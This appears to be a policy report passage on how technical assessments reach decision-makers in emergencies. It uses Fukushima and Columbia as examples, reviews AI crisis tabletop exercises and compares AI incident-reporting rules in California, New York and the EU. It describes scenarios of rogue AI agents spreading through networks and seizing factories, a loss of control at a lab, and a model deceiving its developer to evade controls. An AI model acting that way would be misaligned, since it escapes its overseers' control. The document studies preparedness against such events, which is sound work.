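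The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March disabled much of this arrangement. *Krisenmanagement in kerntechnischen Notfällen* (Koschier, 2022), an Austrian school thesis that takes its chronology largely from the IAEA's report, describes how the plant's staff lost the ability to monitor their reactors. A wave 14 to 15 metres high flooded the site, and within fifteen minutes three reactors had lost even their battery power, and with it their instruments. The plant's emergency team did not know whether reactor 2 still had cooling, and calculated that if it had failed, the core would be exposed at around 9:40 p.m. The government declared a nuclear emergency at 7:03 p.m. People within two kilometres were ordered to leave at 8:50 p.m. At 9:23 p.m. the government extended the evacuation to three kilometres and told everyone else within ten kilometres to stay indoors.

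The team was worried about reactor 2, but reactor 1 was in more immediate danger. Reactor 2 kept its cooling until 14 March, while staff found sharply raised radiation in the reactor 1 building at 9:51 p.m. on the first evening. The evacuation order was still sound, because the officials had acted on a reasonable fear without waiting for proof.

The off-site centre had lost its power and most of its communications, and damaged roads kept many of the expected officials away. The building also lacked filters against radioactive dust, although two years earlier a government review had told the nuclear regulator, NISA, to deal with this. The staff abandoned it on 15 March. By then Prime Minister Naoto Kan and a small group around him had been making the main decisions on the fifth floor of his office in Tokyo, while the crisis centre that collected information from the ministries was in the basement.

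NISA's head, an economist by training, could not answer Kan's technical questions, so Kan turned to the plant's operator, TEPCO. On the morning of 12 March he flew to the plant and questioned its director, Masao Yoshida. That evening Yoshida's staff began pumping seawater into reactor 1 to cool it. TEPCO's representative in the prime minister's office, Ichiro Takekuro, told Yoshida to stop until the authorities expressly instructed him to proceed. Yoshida whispered to an employee to ignore what he was about to say, then announced loudly to the company's video conference that the pumping would stop. It continued. Koschier takes the account of the whisper and the announcement from a 2012 paper by Yoichi Funabashi and Kay Kitazawa, who had both worked on an independent investigation of the accident. The IAEA's account confirms Takekuro's call and Yoshida's refusal.

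Prime Minister Kan had some reason to bypass a regulator that could not brief him, but Takekuro's call shows the risk of doing so. Takekuro, a company representative stationed close to Kan, treated an unfinished discussion among officials as a reason to halt the cooling of a damaged reactor. The engineer in charge had to deceive his own headquarters to keep the cooling going.

SPEEDI was still running, but without data from the plant its operators could not tell how much radioactive material was escaping. They therefore calculated, hour by hour, how a nominal release would spread. The results showed the likely direction of a plume but not its strength. These forecasts went to several government bodies and to Fukushima prefecture, which deleted most of those it received by email. NISA also ran calculations and sent some to the prime minister's crisis centre in the early hours of 12 March.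 Staff there regarded them as rough reference material and did not show them to Kan. The science ministry passed forecasts to the US military from 14 March, nine days before the Japanese public saw any.

The evacuation zones were circles drawn around the plant. Many residents of the town of Namie moved north-west to the Tsushima district, where some of the heaviest fallout came down on 15 March.

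Whether the forecasts would have helped these people is disputed. *Lessons From Fukushima*, an article comparing four investigations of the disaster, dates the first to a Cabinet decision of 24 May 2011, amid mounting public criticism of Kan's crisis management. That investigation, by a government committee chaired by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, concluded that forecasts of direction alone could have helped towns choose when to leave and which way to go. The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which considered SPEEDI too unreliable for drawing evacuation zones without data on the actual release. The commission added that some of the people responsible had known of this weakness before the accident but had neither changed the plans nor built a monitoring network that could have replaced the forecasts.

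The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the Diet's inquiry considered whether Tokyo could have used the forecasts to set evacuation zones, while the government committee also considered whether they could have helped a mayor choose between two roads. Even for a mayor, the forecasts would have been of limited use, because the wind changed several times in those days and a forecast for 12 March revealed little about the wind on the 15th. In 2014 Japan's new nuclear regulator sided with the sceptics and decided to base evacuations on the state of the plant and on measured radiation, without SPEEDI.

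Kan never had the chance to judge the forecasts' value, which is disputed, because they reached his building but not him. This was a failure of the third step. His staff could have told him in two sentences that they knew roughly where a release would go but not how large it would be.

Japan had held a national nuclear exercise every year, and Kan had taken part in one in October 2010. In these exercises, participants met at a working off-site centre, the plant supplied its data, and the forecasts arrived as planned. The scenarios left out a severe accident combined with a natural disaster, so nobody practised working without the off-site centre, the telephones or the release estimate. The Diet's commission found that the exercises had become a formality and had not taught participants what SPEEDI could and could not do.

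Funabashi and Kitazawa report that Niigata prefecture, where an earthquake had damaged a nuclear plant in 2007, planned an exercise for 2010 that combined an earthquake with a nuclear accident. NISA advised against it, saying it would cause unnecessary anxiety among residents, and the prefecture replaced the earthquake with heavy snow.

### Columbia: the request for pictures and the briefing slide

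On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and made a hole in the leading edge of the left wing. On 1 February, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the hole and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven astronauts. Between 17 and 23 January, engineers had tried to get military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs what happened to their requests.

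| Date | What the engineers knew or asked for | What the managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Photo analysts see the strike on film, but no camera shows the damage; their chairman, Bob Page, asks a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, for outside pictures | Hale agrees to look into it |
| 21 January | The team assessing the damage agrees that it needs pictures; its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emails his engineering superiors, and a contractor's manager telephones another shuttle manager, Lambert Austin | Austin asks the military what it would take |
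| 22 January | The team prepares to argue that the pictures are a "mandatory" need | Hale also contacts the military; Linda Ham, who chairs the team of managers running the mission, has the requests stopped, about 90 minutes after Hale's call |
| 23 January | A mission control official, Barbara Conte, raises Rocha's concern with a flight director | He checks with a colleague and calls it "a dead issue" |
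| 24 January | The team presents its analysis, stressing the uncertainties | Ham's meeting hears a short oral summary and concludes that the damage is a matter for repair after landing |
| 29 January | A NASA safety official discusses an offer of military pictures with the head of space flight | He accepts on condition that taking them does not interfere with the mission; nobody takes any |

Before stopping the requests, Ham asked several managers whether anyone had a requirement for the pictures, and they all said no. She did not ask the team analysing the strike. Its members took her decision as a refusal of their own request, although she was partly responding to an earlier one from the photo analysts. They learned that managers would reconsider only for a "mandatory" need, a term most of the team could not explain when investigators asked. They needed the pictures to show that the damage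 might be dangerous enough to justify taking them.

Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

Ham gave reasons for her decision. According to notes that investigators obtained, she said nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage. She also worried that turning the shuttle for the camera would interrupt its scientific experiments. If she had understood the danger and weighed it against these concerns, her refusal would have been like the minister's in the invented AI case. But the investigators found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its contractors had tried to find out how good the pictures would be or what they would cost. Managers also had not looked seriously at what could be done for a damaged shuttle. NASA later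 studied this at the investigators' request and concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but might have been possible.

The engineers' analysis also had weaknesses. They used a program called Crater, which estimates how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects in Crater's test data, and the analysts were handling a mission for the first time without guidance from a more experienced group in California. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers reasoned that Crater usually overestimated damage and that the dense bottom layer of a tile would stop the foam, but they had no tests of foam this large to confirm it. They concluded that they had found no threat to the shuttle's safety. The managers therefore treated a weakly supported reassurance as a strong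 one, rather than overruling a clear warning.

One of the briefing slides made the doubts hard to see. According to its title, a review of test data "indicates conservatism". A manager could easily take this to mean that the predicted damage erred on the safe side, but it referred to the choice of test models. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, counted six levels of headings and indents for eleven simple sentences. "Significant" or "significantly" appeared five times, with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill the crew. The most important information was at the bottom of the slide. The team believed at the time that the piece of foam had a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times larger than the three cubic inches used in the tests. Tufte suggested that the title should have called the models irrelevant.

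The people at Ham's meeting on 24 January did not see the slides. Don McCormack, who ran the room where the engineers supported mission control, summarised their work aloud. Before he spoke, another manager had told the meeting that the crew knew there were "no concerns" about the strike. McCormack said that the analysis was incomplete and that the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle were very uncertain. He also said the analysis did not indicate that heat would burn through the wing. Ham asked whether this meant there was no catastrophic damage and perhaps a tile to replace, and McCormack agreed. A tile specialist then said he thought the flight was safe, but some people listening by telephone could not hear him. The official minutes did not mention the strike.

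Each of the first four steps failed in part. The team's analysis went beyond what its tools could support, and Rocha kept his strongest objection to himself. The requests for pictures reached people who did not know which engineers had made them, or why. At the meeting on 24 January, McCormack told Ham about the uncertainty, and a minute later they were talking about repairs. That meeting is the plainest example of an assessment that was delivered but not understood.

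### Five mechanisms that recur

Five mechanisms caused much of the damage in these cases. Only one requires anyone to have a motive, so honest and competent people can also lose an assessment.

People may have no agreed channel, or may not know about the one that exists. NASA had an official route for requesting military pictures, through a flight dynamics officer, but the engineers went through their own department. Managers then saw the request as a technical wish rather than an urgent operational need. After the request was cancelled, a NASA liaison officer thanked the military for its quick response and asked it not to spend resources on future requests unless they came through the official channel. This probably cleared up the confusion, but it also closed the informal route that had come closest to getting the pictures. An organisation that insists on one channel has to make sure the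 people with the evidence can use it.

Uncertainty gets lost as people summarise. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that information gets "rolled-up" as it rises through a hierarchy. The engineers cut their briefing considerably to fit the schedule, and it still took 40 minutes. At the managers' meeting, the topic took about three. Each summary may be fair to the version before it, but doubts are more easily dropped than the conclusion they qualify. Words such as "significant" or "likely" make the loss worse, since people read them differently. Two days after the meeting, Rocha realised that Ham probably believed the analysis was finished, and wrote to McCormack to correct this. McCormack did tell her, but by then the remaining analysis had also found no danger, so the correction came with another reassurance.

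Assessments sometimes have to pass through a person or office with an interest in the answer. Shuttle managers were responsible for both the schedule and safety. At a review before the previous flight, they had accepted the loss of foam as a tolerable risk, so a serious finding about Columbia would have contradicted their recent decision. The safety staff who might have challenged them depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding. Engineers also shared results selectively. One at NASA's Langley centre simulated landings with two flat tyres, which damage to the wing might have caused, and sent the favourable results to many colleagues but the worst ones to only a few. None of this required anyone to lie, or even to realise that they were distorting the assessment. The accident investigation board recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules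 or costs. An AI developer is in a similar position to the shuttle managers when it reports on a model it sells.

Officials bypass the regular channel because it is slow or because they distrust it. At Fukushima this led to the attempt to stop the seawater injection. The shuttle managers also bypassed their own process. They relied on informal talks with the tile specialist while objecting that the engineers had not used the proper route. But Thornburgh's direct call to Hendrie did a lot of good. He was checking advice he had already received, whereas the shuttle managers used their informal source in place of the team's analysis. A direct call is also less likely to do harm if the caller tells the people in the regular channel the outcome.

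The people who receive an assessment may not be able to interpret it. Kan's staff did not know how to use a forecast that lacked a release estimate. At NASA, nobody in the chain of command for Columbia's flight had the security clearance needed to know what military cameras could do, so the managers who dismissed such pictures as too poor to help were guessing. Hale, the manager who took the photo analysts' request, did hold a Top Secret clearance, and according to Spaceflight Now he had learned how to ask for military images during his years as a flight director. But he had no authority to approve the request, and he called the military without Ham's permission.

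## What the AI exercises held so far have tested

In most AI exercises held so far, as in Japan's nuclear exercises before 2011, the organisers made sure that participants received the technical information. Since 2024 a US government agency and several research institutes have rehearsed AI emergencies, nearly always in tabletop exercises and often for only two hours. At least one developer says it runs its own exercises. The published accounts show a good deal about how officials reason once someone has explained an AI crisis to them, but none describes an exercise in which a real decision-maker received a real developer's assessment through the channels they would use in an emergency.

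### Exercises that included companies

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two tabletop exercises in 2024 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership in which it plans cyber defence with companies and other governments. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the organisers wanted to explore what companies and governments could tell each other about a cyber incident involving an AI system, and how company staff would respond to an incident that develops in several stages.

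CISA wanted to turn the lessons into a playbook for collaborating on AI security incidents. In the second exercise, it tested a draft with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. This was a sensible use of a tabletop exercise, because the people expected to use the playbook could object to it before it was final. CISA published the playbook, which is voluntary, in January 2025.

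CISA lists the exercises' objectives and offers the scenarios to others, but it gives no findings alongside them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell, for example, whether a company was late to recognise the simulated incident or whether officials misread what a company told them. The playbook sets out what companies should share, but that is not evidence of what they shared during the exercises.

Developers also run their own exercises but publish very little about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI told Axios that it does not treat the scenarios in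 its exercises as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

The planning that Curi describes deals more with the political aftermath than with the emergency. The companies work through worst cases, but they concentrate on educating members of Congress, because they expect lawmakers to seek new rules after a disaster. A company may reasonably plan for that, and the same executives may also be rehearsing the first hours of an emergency. But explaining AI to a senator in advance does little to prepare a company to tell a duty officer at night what an agent has done and how sure the engineers are. Practicing that call over a real channel would require someone in government to answer it, and neither OpenAI's statement nor Curi's article mentions a government taking part.

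In other industries, operators join government exercises more directly. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) describes NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026, in which about 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 29 member states and five partner countries spent seven days defending digital versions of their own countries' systems against hackers playing the enemy. In Ireland, more than 90 people took part from a Dublin barracks, including 18 from the electricity company ESB and staff of the health service and the national cyber security centre. A map showed whose simulated power grid was still running. One of the two Irish teams lost control for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering it.

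The organisers of that exercise could watch what players did instead of relying on what players said they would do. But it was not an AI exercise. The newspaper's reporter thought it odd that the danger then dominating the news played such a small part in it. In an AI exercise on this model, a developer's incident team would take the role of ESB's eighteen people.

### Playing the National Security Council

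RAND, a US research organisation, has published the most detailed accounts of AI exercises. Its series, Day After AGI, is named after artificial general intelligence, which is, by one definition, an AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. AGI remains hypothetical, but the scenarios also cover less advanced AI.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players took the roles of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

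In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are under way around the world. The players have to advise the president without knowing who is behind the attacks. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have started to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

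The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's rapid help to lock down networks. Because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, players also looked for measures that would be right whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

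In all four runs, players wanted to switch off infected systems but doubted that the government could do it selectively or on a large scale. They did not know which infrastructure was most exposed, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in two runs also discussed what to ask of the public, and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous.

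The groups differed a good deal in experience. The 50 players across RAND's four runs were seven current or former senior decision-makers, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third run had one government staff member and eleven analysts, nine of them junior, while all eleven players in the fourth run came from the two government categories. RAND's breakdown of the players has no category for developers.

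RAND has used the same format for other emergencies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI helped design, causing a pandemic. In the earlier *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a facilitator again plays the National Security Advisor.

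RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and their fears about its safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players found it hard to distinguish protest from foreign influence, hacking and sabotage, and could not determine who was responsible quickly enough for the answer to be useful.

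The games also raised the concern that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or an understanding of the AI systems involved. This is plausible, but all the players had federal roles, and none had to explain the technical situation to a governor's office. The finding therefore reflects what people in federal roles expect to go wrong in the states.

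RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. The reports on Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and Societal Warfare cover only 21 runs, so a developer's staff may well have played in a simulation that RAND has not written up.

### What the expert's briefing supplies in advance

In both turns of a RAND exercise, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The NRC would not accept this in a nuclear exercise. If the briefing replaces all the steps by which the engineers' assessment would reach the committee, the exercise doesn't test whether the assessment would get there in a real emergency.

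The design of the Robot Insurgency largely confirms this. Most of the work it leaves out would take place in the fictional week between the two turns. In a real emergency, someone would have to recover the agents' traces from damaged networks, identify the model they ran on, rule out a state behind them, and then convince agencies that had perhaps spent the week suspecting China. Any of this could go wrong or take a month. In the exercise, players reconvene and receive the confirmed answer, and their fictional staffs present them with courses of action. As in other tabletop exercises, the organisers have completed the first three of the five steps for them. Players can also question the expert, which makes the fourth step, understanding, much easier than it would be with a two-page summary. They have only the fifth step to do unaided.

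However, in the first turn players get a well-delivered briefing that admits the main question is still open, and they have to act on it. Officials seldom practise this, and it can go badly, as it did for the Columbia managers. The runs therefore usefully tested how players act on an incomplete assessment, even though they could not test how an assessment reaches the officials who decide.

The players also noticed some of the difficulties that the exercise format had removed. Many pointed out that most people with AI expertise work in the private sector, so the government might need partnerships with AI laboratories to analyse a rogue agent quickly. They recognised that the government could not observe the agent's behaviour well by itself and would depend on information from the owners and operators of affected networks. In one run, players added that such an agent would probably have compromised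 much of the world's telecommunications, making ordinary calls and messages unreliable. In the exercise, however, information could not fail to arrive, and the players had no developer or network operator to ask.

In the RAND exercises, Smith and colleagues wanted to learn which judgements officials try to make in an AI crisis, and which capabilities and plans they wish they had. A short format without preparation suits that purpose because researchers can repeat the scenario with many groups. They did not set out to test whether technical assessments reach officials, so these runs are not evidence that the US government could receive one in time.

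The first four runs do give a reason to care whether a technical assessment could reach officials in time. The responses to China and to a rogue AI are mutually exclusive, so a correct attribution that arrives a week late may come after the wrong mobilisation has begun. In future runs, Smith and colleagues may let players analyse and attribute the attack quickly. Comparing those runs with the first four could show how much a fast assessment changes the advice, and so how much it is worth spending to get one, but not whether the assessment would reach officials.

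On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran a simulation in which the main challenge was working out what was happening. It was held alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University in Washington. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI. They played bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government, and had to decide what to believe and coordinate across agencies.

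This comes closer to a real minister's position than a confirmed briefing does. But because the players started from intelligence reports, the exercise did not test how a laboratory would judge its own situation or what it would tell the government. The organisers had introduced the players to the institute's research on AI risks beforehand, which probably made them more likely than most officials to take a loss-of-control report seriously. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such contingencies, and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive manual.

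### What European officials lacked

Shamir and colleagues describe three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 in each country, dealt with a developer they had reasons not to trust fully. RAND Europe designed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In the first turn, criminals carry out large-scale cyberattacks using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the state has publicly backed and funded. In the second, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards as open weights, so anyone can download and run it.

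The officials playing had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks stop being a routine matter for the cyber agencies and become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A nuclear crew has a table for making this kind of judgment. The officials also had no recent review of how exposed their infrastructure was to such attacks, which made it hard to decide what to protect first.

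The officials had no independent way to evaluate FlowGPT, so they depended on the developer's own account of the risks, which the developer gave voluntarily and had an interest in softening. The company was fictional, and how forthcoming it was reflected the scenario's design, but the officials drew on real knowledge of their own governments. Either no national body could have tested the model during the crisis, or the officials did not think they could rely on one. In either case, a real minister would also have to depend on the developer.

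They also lacked information that the developer had not chosen to share. Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted developers and government to exchange information in a structured way, with public funding and procurement as leverage to obtain more. A state that buys a company's services can make sharing information a term of the contract. This leverage worked only for the first turn, because the maker of the open-weight model did not depend on the state in the same way. Being able to test models independently would help in both turns, since the government could download the second model like everyone else.

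Governments could agree on thresholds within months, since the work is mostly drafting. Independent technical capacity takes staff and years to build, and a duty to share information requires a contract or a law. An exercise held next year could reasonably test a threshold, but the gaps in technical capacity and information sharing would probably remain.

The state's stake in FlowGPT also gave ministers reasons not to act against the company. They would have had to admit that they had backed it without controlling it, and to damage an asset they considered strategic. They were in much the same position as the Columbia managers, and even a perfect assessment from independent experts would not have removed their reluctance to hear it.

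### How the exercises compare

| Exercise | Did a real developer play? | Who supplied the technical assessment? | Did it travel over a real channel? | What have the organisers published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, two in 2024 | Yes, AI companies | Not public | No sign of it; both were tabletop exercises | Objectives, scenarios and a playbook |
| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | None mentioned | Ambiguous intelligence written into the scenario | No | A short article |
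| RAND, Robot Insurgency, four runs from spring 2025 | None in the breakdown of players | An expert who briefed the players | No | A full report |
| RAND, Viral Uplift, ten runs | None mentioned | An expert, under the series' standard format | No | A report |
| RAND, Societal Warfare, seven runs, June 2025 to April 2026 | None mentioned | An expert, under the series' standard format | No | A report |
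| RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute and Mila, three countries | No, a fictional one | The scenario, including the fictional developer's account | No | A report |
| OpenAI's own exercises | Yes, its own staff | Not public | Not public | A short statement to the press |

The organisations that published the most about their exercises had no real developer's secrets to protect, because no real developer appears in their accounts. When real companies took part, the public has seen only the exercise's objectives or a press statement. The companies would have good reasons to keep some details private, such as which of their defences failed. But without a public evaluation, other developers and governments cannot learn from whatever went wrong.

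### Which countries have run AI exercises

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares how well 24 countries have prepared for risks from advanced AI. The conference is an international organisation based in China, and researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the work. They used public records up to 31 August 2026 to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. Seven countries reached the top two tiers on the indicator that covers sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises.

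Under the rules for these tiers, each of the seven has taken part in at least one multinational exercise with an AI scenario since January 2024, and has also signed an agreement to share information about AI risks or issued a joint warning or guidance with another country. At least seven countries have therefore taken part in such an exercise. Some of the other 17 may have too, because a country that had joined an exercise but had no such agreement or joint publication would be placed in the third tier.

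A second indicator covers the response to AI incidents at home, and about 40% of the countries reached its top two tiers. To qualify, a country needs an emergency plan that covers AI, some arrangement for coordination, review or recovery, and a record of either holding an exercise or handling a real incident. The 40% may therefore include countries that have never held an exercise.

Neither figure measures the quality of the exercises. A half-day discussion counts as much as a week on simulated networks, and the World Internet Conference cautions that an arrangement may exist even if no evidence of it was found. The researchers looked for records of exercises mainly from regional networks of computer emergency teams. These teams practise defending against attackers, and their exercises may include AI without requiring any developer to report that it has lost control of a model. For cross-border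 practice, the researchers recommend named specialist contacts in each country and agreed deadlines for responding. They cite Polaris II, an exercise that the World Health Organization held in April 2026 to test how information and staff would move between countries in an outbreak.

Some governments have practised more than the public record shows. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs about a cyberattack three days earlier on the Department for Work and Pensions, in which the attackers had apparently used AI tools. According to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026), he said the government had prepared for the scenario and that "a well-rehearsed plan was then put into action". The department took some online services offline as a precaution, and the government said regular payments continued. Burnham's remarks, as Vanguard reports them,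 do not identify the rehearsal, so nobody outside government can compare the plan with what happened.

His claim and Huang's complaint that no plan exists can both be true. A hacked ministry is a familiar kind of emergency, whatever tools the attacker used. The ministry can see the attack in its own systems and disconnect them without waiting for a developer to call. The government would not have that view of a loss of control inside a company's laboratory.

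### What findings from small groups can support

Nearly all of these findings come from players' comments in discussion and the organisers' notes. Nobody measured how long a message took or whether a minister could explain it afterwards. Even agreement between groups can be weaker evidence than it seems, because the exercise itself can prompt it. In all four Robot Insurgency runs, players discussed who was behind the attack, but the scenario had withheld that fact and the organisers had invited players to consider the question. The European officials likewise discussed open-weight models after the second turn had presented them with one.

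Even where nobody prompted the players, the evidence comes from only four groups, and they were not a random sample. RAND looked first for officials whose offices dealt with AI, and added people who had shown an interest in the subject or whom its own experts recommended. It also made small changes to the scenario between runs. If the four had been a random sample of all the groups that might have played, and all four had raised a point, the share of groups that would raise it could still be as low as 47%. At that share, four groups in a row would raise it about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

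The organisers' judgement also shapes the results. Smith and colleagues had notetakers record the capabilities that players asked for and those that the discussion implied. A reported need may therefore be a former deputy secretary's request or a RAND analyst's inference. One of the partners in Europe was the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, and one of the main conclusions there was that governments need independent capacity to test models. The conclusion may well be right, but a sceptical finance ministry would also want support for it from another source. The American and European results confirm each other less strongly than two unrelated studies would, because both used RAND's method.

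Small exercises are better at showing that something is missing. If senior officials cannot agree on whether they face a national crisis, their government has no threshold that these officials know and accept. One session is enough to establish that. Such findings are stronger in the American runs because the players were officials who follow AI, and they are more likely than others to know of an existing plan or a useful contact. If they could not name one, a minister who rarely thinks about AI would probably do no better.

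The same discussions cannot show that the remedies would work. Players asked for a rapid capability to analyse AI models, a back channel to China and shutdown switches in robots, but they did not have to use them. Some could fail for reasons that only use would reveal. For example, an analysis team might lack access to the developer's logs, or a shutdown switch might itself be open to attack. These exercises also measured too little to help establish whether performance in an exercise predicts performance in an emergency.

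How useful a remark is to someone planning the next exercise therefore does not depend on how many groups made it. All four groups wanted to know who was responsible, as any government would have expected, but only one considered that the agents might have compromised the telephones and networks the whole response relied on. An organiser can test this by taking away the usual channels and seeing whether the assessment still reaches the minister.

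## Setting alarm levels and reporting deadlines, and how notification went in 2026

An evaluator can call a notification late only if a rule states when it was due. The rule has to specify the event that triggers notification, when the time limit starts, how long it lasts and which office must be notified. A nuclear plant's emergency plan specifies all four in advance. An AI developer can draw on legal texts from California, New York and the European Union, and on several proposals from researchers. In the invented case, the engineer finds the copied passwords at 2:10 a.m. and the minister decides at eight. None of the legal texts would require anyone to tell the government between those times.

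### What California, New York and the EU require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

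In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how they can do so. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show by other means that it complies with the act, according to a comparison of the three jurisdictions in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

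| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Theft of a model or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls | The same | Serious incidents, including irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, up to 15 days for other harm |
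| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that it happened, or has facts enough for a reasonable belief | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority | The European Commission's AI Office |
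| Can that body interpret it? | It must review reports; the law does not require technical staff | It must review reports, and can charge large developers for its costs | The Commission can demand information and access to the model |

Most of the incidents in the two states' shared definition involve harm that has already happened. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes theft of a model's weights or loss of control reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only a model's deception of its developer can be reportable before anyone is harmed, and only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

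The night-shift engineer knows of a break-in and some copied passwords. Nobody is hurt, and she has no sign that the agent deceived the company, so neither state would require a report. A company whose model was stolen would also not have to report the theft until somebody used the model to injure people. A definition this narrow is better suited to recording past harm than to raising an alarm, though it makes the duty easier to enforce. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that fails to report an incident risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

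When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. SB 53 does not define "discovering" an incident, so a developer could argue that it discovered one only when its investigation ended. New York's 72 hours also start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to wait for certainty. An exercise can test this difference by supplying the facts in stages and having the evaluator note when a reasonable engineer would have believed that an incident had occurred and when the company's lawyers agreed.

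Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Zhang and colleagues expect this to let California respond rapidly, but the shorter deadline applies only to events that already meet the narrow definition. The developer must also work out which authority is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident" and send the urgent report there. Choosing between the local police, a federal agency and a hospital regulator, for example, could use up much of the time that the rule was meant to save.

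A report can meet either state's requirements without containing a technical assessment. The reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer could honestly provide all of this in four sentences without saying how sure its engineers are, what may happen next or which responses would work. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but does not have to.

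The EU asks for more. Signatories of the code must describe the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and the root cause, according to a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These items would serve an inquiry well but would help a minister less in the first days, because nearly all of them concern the past and the first update may be a month away.

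### From the reporting office to the person who decides

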